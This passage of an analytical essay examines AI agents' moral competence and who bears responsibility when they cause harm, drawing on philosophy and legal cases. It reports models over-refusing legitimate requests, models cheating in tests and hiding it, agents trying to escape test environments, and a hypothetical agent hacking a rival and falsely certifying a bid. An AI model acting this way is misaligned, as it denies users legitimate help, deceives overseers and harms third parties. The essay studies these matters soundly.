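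Some of these changes are defensible. A reader may reasonably discount what someone says in their own defence, and the verdicts changed most in ambiguous cases, where thoughtful people might also waver. Changes caused by how the researchers asked for a verdict are harder to excuse. A model gave the same verdict under all three ways of asking in only 35.7% of cases. Part of this inconsistency may come from the scoring, because one way of asking produced free-form advice that another model had to sort into categories. Two people who sorted a sample of this advice agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

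In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could strongly affect models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up.

Developers can make a model's moral verdicts more consistent without making them fairer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training a model on moral arguments that the model itself had scored. The training reduced how often reversing the order of the options changed its verdict, from 14.3% of pairs to 6.6%. But when given each side's account of a conflict in turn, the model still favored whoever was telling the story about 44% of the time, compared with 45% before training. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples reduced this figure to about 27%.

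People's moral judgments can also waver. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites psychological experiments suggesting that background noise or the smell of cinnamon rolls can affect them. It reports similar biases in models when a prompt contains emotional material unrelated to the case. Such wavering doesn't prove that models lack moral understanding, unless it proves that people lack it too.

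The philosopher Seth Lazar is more optimistic about models. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he describes an experiment in which his group asked models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 written cases, with and without distracting material. The distractions made little difference to which features capable models picked out. Perhaps models notice the right features but don't always give them the right weight.

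In another experiment, the group had models write marking schemes for moral arguments, which philosophers had done for an earlier test. The models' schemes scored as high as 89%, and the group judged them clearer than the philosophers'. Lazar concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable" for models.

May, by contrast, does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence. The two philosophers disagree less than it seems, because Lazar's strongest claim is about recognising and understanding reasons, which he separates from acting on them. May wants evidence that a system's reasons explain its answer, which a good marking scheme does not provide.

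Looking inside models might show whether they understand morality, but the results so far are inconclusive. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines neurons, which are simple processing units, that seem to respond to morality, and compares their role in moral choices with their role in choices governed by other standards. In one test, the neurons mattered more for the moral choices in only 4 of 14 models, and in only 2 after adjusting for how sharply each model separated the options to begin with. Overall, the neurons responded more to the topics of the moral examples than to the moral standard itself. This would be expected if models only recognise moral topics. But a model might use the same neurons to apply moral and other standards, so the lack of special moral neurons does not show that it can't apply moral standards.

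### Judging one way and acting another

The healthcare study's main finding is that models rated responsibility much as people did but allocated the kidney differently. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated Patient B's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.42 on average, and models rated it at 4.43. But 67.6% of people then gave the kidney to Patient A, while models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and those without it 24.7%. Most models nearly always chose at random.

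When the models say Patient B is responsible, they may well understand what responsibility implies. They rated it more unfair than people did to decide on the basis of B's behaviour (5.6 compared with 3.9 on a seven-point scale). In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, models that held B highly responsible but chose at random mostly acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside in favour of equal treatment. A doctor could likewise consistently think that a smoker brought his illness on himself and that hospitals should not punish him for it.

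Hosseini and colleagues mostly interpret the gap as a stable commitment to fairness, although they also call it a deficit in turning moral knowledge into action. The first interpretation fits their data better. The "decisions" were answers to questions about imaginary patients, so they don't show how an agent would behave if it controlled a real waiting list.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) used a language model to generate 1,290 requests for help in getting around a rule. Some of the rules were sound, while others were unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose them, or deserved an exception in the user's case. Across 18 set-ups, models helped with 24.6% of the requests to evade rules that did not deserve compliance and 4.2% of the requests to evade sound ones. In more than half of their refusals in the first group, the models discussed why the rule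 might not deserve compliance.

The risk of spreading dangerous information explains only part of this. Models still refused 59.6% of the time when a request needed no such information and the rule did not deserve compliance. The most helpful models were not necessarily the best at telling such rules from sound ones. Grok 4 helped evade 58% of the rules that did not deserve compliance, but also a third of the sound ones.

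Lazar blames these refusals on how developers train models to behave, and thinks the models are capable of better. If so, the refusals are poor evidence for premise 2. A clerk who sees that a rule is unjust and enforces it anyway has understood the reason against it, and we would usually blame her more for that. However, the automated judge that scored the answers overcounted those in which a model had considered whether the rule deserved compliance, so models probably recognised the problem less often than these figures suggest.

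On Fischer and Ravizza's account, an agent needs only a limited ability to act on the reasons it recognises. The difference between 24.6% and 4.2% is some evidence of that ability. The evidence would be stronger if the requests had come in matched pairs, like those about the heating. The sound and unsound rules appeared in different stories, so models may have responded to other differences between the stories.

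### Commitments and feelings

If a model has moral commitments of its own, its judgments should be consistent with one another. Lazar's group tested models for this consistency using sets of seven statements, each giving a stronger reason for choosing it than the one before. A set might describe saving one life, then two, then five. Models then chose between each statement and an unrelated option. A model with coherent preferences should pick the statement more often as the reason gets stronger. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a model without the usual training as an assistant scored 10%. This training therefore appears to make preferences much more coherent, but not fully so.

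Commitments should also survive a change of instructions. The Decoder's *same prompt different morals how frontier ai models diverge on ethical dilemmas* reports on Philosophy Bench, a test in which models are told to judge actions either by moral rules or by their results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach the most. If one line from an operator can replace a model's moral outlook, it is hard to regard that outlook as the model's own. Other models changed less, but a model that resists such instructions may do so only because its developer trained it to.

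Premise 2 is therefore too sweeping for the best current models. They can use the content of what they read to make plans, and can usually pick out the moral reasons in a written case. It is still unclear how reliably agents act on those reasons over hundreds of steps when nobody has pointed out the relevant facts, and whether they have any commitments of their own.

No test of behaviour can settle whether a model feels concern for anyone. Models learn from text by people who do feel concern, so a model that felt nothing could still describe guilt convincingly, and even act to spare others pain. We have more evidence about other people's feelings, because their bodies and brains are like ours. Lazar raises the possibility that models' moral judgments depend on internal circuits that function as emotions do. Finding such circuits would help explain how models make those judgments, but we would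 still need a theory of consciousness to know whether the model felt anything.

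## Whether someone must be responsible when the machine is not

According to premise 4 of the instruction argument, if an AI agent causes harm and is not morally responsible for it, its programmers and operators bear all the responsibility. But blame doesn't pass to them just because the agent is not to blame. They are to blame only if they had enough control and knowledge themselves, and some philosophers think that the people behind learning machines often lack both.

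### Matthias on learning machines

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias begins with the usual rule that the operator is responsible when a machine works as specified and the manufacturer when it doesn't. He explains that a manual gives the operator control over the machine by telling her what it will do, and that this control makes her responsible.

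Sometimes no one has enough control over a machine. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss, and society bears the cost. If he is right, premise 4 fails even for a remote-controlled machine that doesn't learn.

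He argues that learning machines will make such cases common:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They have enough control only if they can predict what it will do.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do.
4. So they are not responsible for what it does.

Matthias supports the third step by describing how the programmer has become a "creator of 'software organisms'". A programmer who writes every line of a program can check every line, so any error is hers. Someone who trains a neural network can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If the machine keeps learning while in use, earlier test results may no longer hold, and its maker has to allow some mistakes because it learns by trial and error.

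In one of his examples, the elevators in an office tower learn the building's traffic patterns. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

Matthias doesn't think we can avoid the problem by having people check everything. A program that looks for lung cancer in places without a pathologist would be pointless if a pathologist had to confirm each result. He doesn't expect us to give up learning machines either, because fixed programs can't handle tasks such as exploring planets. He concludes that society has to find a way to deal with the gap.

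Today's AI agents fit his description only in part. Most keep the same weights while they work, so developers can test the finished model before release, which is impossible with elevators that keep changing. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the web pages, files and messages it reads, and nobody can test it on all of those in advance.

### A weapon that chooses its own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI kills them deliberately, knowing that they are surrendering, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI does it.

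Sparrow considers the programmers first. If they were careless, they are responsible. But they may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming them then would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and Sparrow agrees that officers are responsible for today's weapons on the same basis. But he thinks this reasoning would not apply to a weapon that really chose its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence its choices without determining them.

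That leaves the machine. Sparrow argues that we can't hold it responsible unless we can punish it, and that we can't punish it unless it can suffer. Its suffering would also have to matter enough to us that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if we punished it and later found out it was innocent.

Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe our enemies that much respect for their lives, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets too fast for people.

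Sparrow's argument relies on an assumption much like the one behind premise 4. He holds that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does, and that people have less responsibility the more the machine's choices are its own. Premise 4 assigns all the responsibility to people because the machine has none. Both treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided between people and machines, but as in the case of the hired thug, one party's guilt need not reduce another's.

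Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers shows the difficulty. He says young children can't be responsible for killing but act too independently for their commanders to control them, so no one is responsible when they kill civilians. Most of us would surely disagree. A commander who gives rifles to ten-year-olds and sends them into a village is responsible for the deaths, partly because he chose soldiers too young to know better.

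The argument is more convincing when the officer had good reason to trust the weapon. If years of careful testing gave no sign that it would kill prisoners, it seems unfair to try her for a massacre.

### The elevator analogy

The AI Futures essay uses elevators to argue for the opposite conclusion. About a hundred years ago, elevators had human operators. The essay's author knows of no one who complained of a responsibility gap when automatic elevators replaced these operators. Responsibility for accidents moved to the manufacturer if the design was faulty, to the building's owner if the maintenance was poor, or to the passenger if she misused the elevator.

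In each of these cases, someone did something wrong. The analogy shows that removing the operator needn't excuse anyone else, but it doesn't show that someone is always at fault. Suppose Matthias's learning elevators were well designed and maintained, and the executive pressed the right button. Then nobody on the essay's list is to blame for his missed meeting. One could reply that the manufacturer should have known that elevators learning by trial and error would sometimes strand people, and should have set a maximum wait. That is a good reply, but it works by showing that the problem was foreseeable.

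The essay also defines a "responsibility gap" differently, as a case where someone is responsible but nobody can hold them to account, such as an accident caused by a person who has since died. By this definition, a machine that is not a moral agent can't create a gap, because it was never responsible. But in Matthias's cases neither the machine nor any person is responsible, so the essay's argument doesn't apply to them. Such differences are common in this debate. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) compares the definitions and argues that the concept itself is defective.

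### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Matthias's second step doesn't make clear whether people must foresee the particular harm or only that harm of that kind might well happen.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander can control a risk without controlling the particular harm. In his example, a drone has orders to patrol an area and attack legitimate targets, but it mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters and bombs them. Himmelreich says that someone controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

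- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this definition, the commander does not control whether the drone bombs these soldiers, since in many similar situations it would have recognised that they were surrendering. But she does control whether anyone faces the risk of a wrongful bombing, because sending the drone creates that risk and she could keep it on the ground. Himmelreich argues that this gives her as much control as responsibility requires.

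However, control over a risk is easy to have. Everyone who drives to work controls whether her car puts pedestrians at risk, but we don't blame careful drivers for every accident. A commander would have just as much control over the risk whether the drone made this mistake on one patrol in ten or one in a million. Her responsibility depends on what she knew, or should have known, about the risk, and Himmelreich deliberately sets that question aside.

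In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can't control or predict with any precision. She makes no effort to identify or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, even though she couldn't have known what it would do. So responsibility gaps can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs then challenges people who believe in gaps to name conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. He thinks nobody has made clear when gaps occur, though he doesn't deny that they exist.

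Such conduct is hard to find. Bridge builders have always had an excuse if a bridge fell for a reason no one could have known about. Developers and operators of learned agents can have the same excuse, and it may be true more often.

AI agents can also remove someone we would otherwise have blamed. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company lies to a customer to get her off the phone. We blame the clerk, but perhaps not the company if it trained and supervised him well. If a carefully tested agent tells the same lie, there is no clerk to blame, and the company isn't necessarily more to blame than before. Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap requires that a person who did the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that this depends on which person and circumstances we imagine. That is true, but when an agent takes over an existing job, we often know quite well what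 we would have thought of an employee who did the same.

Matthias demands too much certainty when he argues that statistical predictions don't help us decide who is responsible. His reason is that knowing 97% of elevators perform within 1% of their best doesn't guarantee that a particular elevator won't make an error. But a drunk driver can't predict whether he will hit anyone, and probably won't, and we still blame him if he does. Similarly, in Gray Swan's tests, one model cheated in nearly two-thirds of runs. An operator who had read those results and let the model manage her customers' records couldn't say which record it would damage, but she couldn't reasonably claim to be surprised if it damaged some.

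Matthias comes close to admitting this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators if the manual doesn't properly explain the dangers. He calls this "a different point". But a person harmed by an AI agent may care much more about whether the company should have released it than about whether anyone could have predicted its exact actions.

The remaining difficulty is how broadly to describe the kind of harm developers must foresee. If they only have to foresee that an agent might do something bad, they are always responsible, as premise 4 implies, but if they have to foresee a break-in at Hugging Face in July to steal the answers to a test, they never are. A sensible description is specific enough that developers would have known what precautions to take. OpenAI had asked its models to exploit security flaws, had switched off safeguards,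 and had already detected suspicious activity in June. It could see that the models might try to get out of the test environment without knowing which company they would attack, so the case for a responsibility gap there is weak.

### Living with gaps

Some harms will remain that no one could reasonably have foreseen. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who think this is acceptable. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse although nobody is culpable, and we tolerate this as long as everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller say the same about AI, provided that it lowers the total risk, keeps each person's risk as low as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

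Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable but object that the comparison with bridges assumes what it needs to show. We have standards of reasonable care for bridges, but people still disagree about whether we can set similar ones for AI. Until we have them, a company can say that it took every reasonable precaution, and nobody can easily show otherwise.

Responsibility gaps may also cause harm themselves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can legitimately escape blame will try less hard to prevent accidents. This worry is less serious if Königs is right that gaps occur only when everyone has taken due care, since careless people would still face blame. But the worry still applies if people wrongly believe that the machine's involvement excuses them. Victims may also go without compensation, and John Danaher has warned that people who want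 someone to blame may pick a scapegoat.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher nevertheless argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when moral considerations conflict and no option is fully right. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may make a defensible choice and still feel guilty for years. If a machine chose, nobody would have to carry that burden.

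This could be a benefit, but someone still has to decide to use the machine and what it should aim for. People can also abuse this reasoning. The Michigan officials who used MiDAS to avoid blame weren't facing a tragic choice when they let it accuse thousands of innocent people. Danaher claims only that some gaps are good, and it would be unwise to let those who benefit from a gap decide whether it is a good one.

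The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He thinks our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include machines, because we can impose sanctions on an AI system and correct its behaviour. But we also correct dogs without thinking that they owe the people they bite an explanation. Even if Tigard is right, his argument doesn't support premise 4, because he closes the gap by holding the machine responsible.

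### Four kinds of gap

So far, "responsibility" has mostly meant blameworthiness. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused on this too narrowly, and they distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to each other | A doctor who used AI for a diagnosis and can't tell her patient the reasons for it |
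| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A government that bases decisions on a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, or their ability or will to fulfil it | Managers who look only at the technical benefits of AI |

Their "moral accountability" is close to what this discussion has called answerability, and it need not involve blame.

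An agent built with machine learning can cause harm for which no one is culpable, but only when careful people could not have foreseen that kind of harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that this culpability gap existed before machine learning, since large bureaucracies can produce it too.

It opens a gap in moral accountability much more often. When the travel company's agent books a layover at an airport that closes at midnight, the company may be unable to tell the customer why, because nobody can work out the reason from the model's weights. The agent's written reasoning can help, as it did when OpenAI's investigators found that their agents had tried to hide cheating, but it may not be the real explanation. The gap is only partial, because the company can still say why it used an agent, what it told the agent to do, and why no one checked the booking.

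The gap in public accountability depends more on who builds and runs the software than on whether it learns. Caseworkers who met the public used to have a lot of discretion. When a government automates their decisions, much of that discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, who may work for a private contractor that can't or won't explain a mistake. Michigan laid off many of its caseworkers when it introduced MiDAS, and the layoffs made it harder for people to appeal.

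An agent does not by itself create a gap in active responsibility, because people keep their duties whether or not they recognise them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that preventing their bad effects is not her job. They also describe soldiers who know that they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or can't resist pressure from their superiors. Selling an agent as needing no supervision could easily encourage both failings.

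In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That is a different problem from the one he described in 2004, because people who break rules and get away with it are still responsible for breaking them.

Premise 4 is therefore more plausible if "responsible" means answerable than if it means blameworthy. The people who build an agent and set it to work nearly always owe some explanation of what they did, even when none of them deserves blame for the result.

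### Many hands and no hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) contrasts this with what Philip Pettit called a problem of "no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. The Therac-25 accidents look like a case of many hands, since there was plenty of responsibility and the difficulty was in dividing it among those involved.

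A voting example shows how no one could be responsible. A hospital uses an AI agent to draft drug orders, and three pharmacists check each one. The hospital's software approves an order if a majority judges the dose safe and a majority judges that the order matches the patient. Suppose the pharmacists split as the heater company's directors did. Farah thinks the dose is safe and the order matches the patient, Goran thinks only that the dose is safe, and Hana thinks only that the order matches. The software approves the order, though two of the three pharmacists would have refused it.

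If the order harms the patient, Goran and Hana can both say that they were against it. Farah can't, so if she was careless, there is still someone to blame. But with a third question, all three can oppose an order that the software approves:

| | Is the dose safe? | Is it the right patient? | Is it safe with her other drugs? | Would this person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Yes | Yes | No | No |
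| Goran | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Pettit argues that in cases like this, no individual is responsible for the decision. Braham and van Hees disagree in *Voids or Fragmentation*, arguing that people are responsible for an outcome if they are capable of moral agency, contributed to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that would have made their contribution less likely. Farah could have answered no to all three questions. The dose would then have had only Goran's yes, and the software would have refused the order.

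To do this, Farah would have had to say that the dose was unsafe when she believed it was safe. Braham and van Hees think such strategic voting can be reasonable in a committee. In a hospital it probably isn't, because other staff may rely on her answer. If the pharmacists must answer each question honestly, none of them had a reasonable way to stop the order, and there is a "responsibility void". This void doesn't depend on the AI agent, since it could also arise if a doctor had drafted the order.

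Braham and van Hees also prove a general result about when groups can avoid voids. It concerns what they call fragmentation, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is split equally between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Those who voted for Alice are partly responsible for the choice of a social choice theorist but not for the choice of a man. For those who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round. Only the chair is responsible for both.

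According to the theorem, when a decision has at least three possible outcomes, only a dictatorship, in which one person can force any outcome, can always avoid both voids and fragmentation. So a group without a dictator can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. Braham and van Hees think it should usually accept fragmentation, because voids could let culpable managers off after disasters such as the gas leak at Bhopal.

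This is another problem for premise 4, which assumes there is a single thing, "all the responsibility", for people to bear. A developer might be responsible for an agent's tendency to cut corners, an operator for giving it access to medical records, and a user for telling it to hurry. Each would then be responsible for part of what went wrong, and perhaps none for all of it.

The theorem doesn't remove Matthias's worry, because it assumes that people know the relevant facts about their situation. Braham and van Hees recognise that there can be "epistemic voids", where everyone has good reason to rule out what then happens. They think these are rare in committees but admit that this is less reassuring in other settings.

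Even when there is a void, someone may be responsible for creating it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use a strict test, by which a party is responsible for a harm only if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen. Two factories on a river each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If both dump their waste at the same moment, neither could have saved the fish alone, so by this test neither is responsible. (By Braham and van Hees's test both are, since each could have avoided contributing.)

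Now suppose that factory A decides first, and factory B sees what it does. If A doesn't dump its waste, B can save the fish, and will be responsible if it kills them. If A dumps its waste, the fish die whatever B does, so B isn't responsible. A isn't responsible either, because it couldn't have guaranteed their survival when B might have killed them. But A could have made sure that someone would be responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov call this "second-order" responsibility, or responsibility for the fact that no one is responsible.

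The hospital is in a similar position to factory A. It could have had the software ask each pharmacist whether to approve the order, and all three would have said no. If the hospital could have foreseen that its procedure might approve orders that everyone opposed, it is responsible for using that procedure, even if no pharmacist is to blame for what happened to the patient.

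## How courts and statutes treat harm by a machine without intent

Courts have to decide who is responsible for a harm, because if nobody else has to pay, the victim bears the loss. But they can often decide who pays without deciding who deserves blame. The outcome usually depends on a narrower question, such as whether a company knew a certain fact or took reasonable care.

Suppose a catering company tells its AI agent to win a contract to supply lunches to a group of schools. The agent finds a security flaw in a rival caterer's file server, breaks in, reads the rival's draft bid and offers the schools a slightly lower price. The bid form includes a declaration that the bidder hasn't seen a competitor's prices, and the agent ticks the box. The company wins the contract. Nobody at the company asked for a break-in or knows about it.

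### Six doctrines and one break-in

Lawyers could approach this case through six doctrines, which differ in whose state of mind matters:

| Doctrine | Whose state of mind matters | What the other side has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes of intent | The accused's | The accused meant to do the forbidden act |
| Knowledge in contract law | That of a party to the contract | The party knew, or should have known, a certain fact |
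| Negligence | Nobody's, strictly speaking | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and this caused the harm |
| Vicarious liability | The employee's | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job |
| Product liability | Usually nobody's | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm |
| Strict liability | Nobody's | A dangerous thing or activity for which the defendant is answerable caused the harm |

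If an employee broke into a server, she would be guilty of hacking. The company might be guilty too, at least in the United States, where courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits at work for its benefit. When an AI agent does the same thing, there is no guilty employee, so the company can't be convicted on that basis.

In common-law countries, the schools can often get out of the contract if a false statement, even an innocent one, persuaded them to sign. To win damages for fraud, however, they would have to show that the company knew the declaration was false or didn't care whether it was true. If an employee had read the rival's bid and ticked the box, a court would normally treat her knowledge as the company's. It is much less clear that a court would treat what an AI agent has read the same way.

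The rival could sue for negligence, meaning failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. It might argue that the caterer should have restricted what the agent could do online, or that the developer had seen such break-ins in testing and released the model anyway. But the rival would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for a stranger's carelessness when the only loss is financial, such as a lost contract. The claim would also fail against a defendant that had taken reasonable care. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents.

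Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, such as an employer's liability for a wrong by an employee. An employee who hacks a competitor to win a contract is trying to do her job, so her employer may have to pay the competitor even if it supervised her carefully. But an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so strictly speaking it hasn't committed a wrong for which the company could be liable. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should still treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since otherwise companies could escape liability for mistakes by replacing their staff with AI.

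Under product liability, the rival would sue the developer for selling a defective product. It wouldn't have to prove what anyone at the developer knew, but it would have to prove the defect, and a single break-in may not be enough. American courts often ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable safer design, so the two sides would repeat much of the argument about carelessness. Product liability also mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so it may not cover the rival's lost contract.

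Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. Courts have traditionally imposed it on people who keep wild animals or use explosives. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who compares a company whose AI breaks into other systems to a tiger owner who didn't lock the cage. Nelson's point is that the owner knew what the tiger might do, which is an argument about carelessness. But tiger owners are usually liable even if they locked the cage. Strict liability would help the rival only if a court decided that running a bidding agent is dangerous in the way that keeping a tiger is, which seems unlikely for software that mostly fills in forms.

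So the rival may well have no good claim, although it would probably have had one if a person had done the same thing. The outcome depends largely on whether courts attribute the agent's conduct and knowledge to the company. Courts had to answer a simpler version of that question long before AI agents existed.

### Programs that do what their programmers wrote

At about 12:45 a.m. one day in October 1969, Alfred Bockhorst, a Kansas driver whose car insurance had lapsed, had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for a new premium to his insurer State Farm's local representative and told him about the accident. The representative forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. State Farm's computer then automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 that morning, about 45 minutes before the accident.

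State Farm refused to cover Bockhorst. Under Kansas law, a company gives up a right only if it knows the facts and acts intentionally. State Farm argued that it had done neither, because a computer process had unavoidably reinstated his policy. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit rejected this argument in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972). The judges held that if a computer "does not think like a man, it is man's fault," because it operates only on the information and directions that its human programmers supply.

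This is premise 1 of the instruction argument, but the result didn't really depend on it. Several State Farm employees knew about the accident before the company issued the new policy, and the judges treated each part of the company as knowing what the other parts knew. State Farm also conceded that the computer would never have processed the payment if the company's representative had mentioned the accident. The judges could therefore trace the reinstatement to particular people's mistakes.

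In the catering case, no employee knew about the break-in or left out a fact that would have prevented it. The schools could use the ruling on shared knowledge only if the agent counted as a part of the company that can know things. The Tenth Circuit gives them little help, since it described State Farm's computer as "an unimaginative mechanical device".

The Singapore courts relied more heavily on the instruction argument in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had set the software to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each whenever the exchange had hardly any orders. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange with hardly any orders, and Quoine's software bought ether on behalf of some customers at roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

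Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. But no human on either side knew about these trades until the programs had made them, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

B2C2's trading program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) reasoned that such a program can generally do only what its programmer has programmed it to do. The judges therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit such mistakes. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The court upheld the trades and held that Quoine had broken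 its contract by cancelling them.

Two features of the ruling could still be useful for learned agents. The judges expected Boonen to have foreseen only mistakes of this type, not this particular one, which is also the sensible reply to Matthias's worry about prediction. They also took into account anything that the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the contract was made. If a manager at the catering company had found the rival's prices in the agent's notes and let it submit the bid anyway, she could not defend herself by saying she hadn't known about them when she switched it on.

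But the main test doesn't work for an agent that nobody programmed to do what it did. The engineers who trained the caterer's model were not thinking about school lunches, so if their knowledge is what counts, nobody knew the declaration was false. The trial judge anticipated this problem and wrote that the law would need to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". SCL's *Explainable machine learning* likewise warns that the programmer's knowledge may be the wrong thing to look at when a machine has learned to make its decisions. It also quotes the UK Supreme Court's hopeful remark that judges who can identify a corporation's governing mind will no doubt be able to identify a robot's.

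Basing the test on whether a program is deterministic is also misleading. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes deterministic programs as giving the same output for the same input and as applying rules that someone has programmed. Hand-written software usually has both properties, but a language model can have the first without the second. If an operator switches off the random choice of text, the model will in principle respond to the same input in the same way every time, even though no programmer wrote the rule it follows. Looking into Boonen's mind was justified because he had chosen the price, not because the program was predictable.

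Lord Mance, a British judge who dissented in the appeal, proposed a test that doesn't depend on the programmer. He would have asked what a person would have realised on seeing the trades. B2C2 realised something was wrong the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance thought the law should let Quoine cancel trades that anyone would at once recognise as the result of a fundamental error, provided that no innocent third party would suffer.

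A similar test for the caterer would be what someone at the company would have realised if she had seen what the agent saw. She would have known the declaration was false. This seems a better way to deal with learned agents, though it would make companies answer for facts that no human there knew. The test would also be hard to apply to a company that keeps no record of what its agents read.

### Companies that blame their machines

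Some companies have tried to benefit from the absence of a human decision. In 2024, Air Canada had to defend what its website's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot suggested he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the website said he couldn't apply afterwards, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

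Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia for negligent misrepresentation. According to Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, he had to prove that:

- the airline owed him a duty of care;
- what it told him was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it had been negligent in telling him this;
- he had reasonably relied on it;
- he had lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that Moffatt received $650.88 in damages.

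The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person. Companies are normally liable for what their representatives tell customers, so describing a chatbot as a representative doesn't help a company avoid liability.

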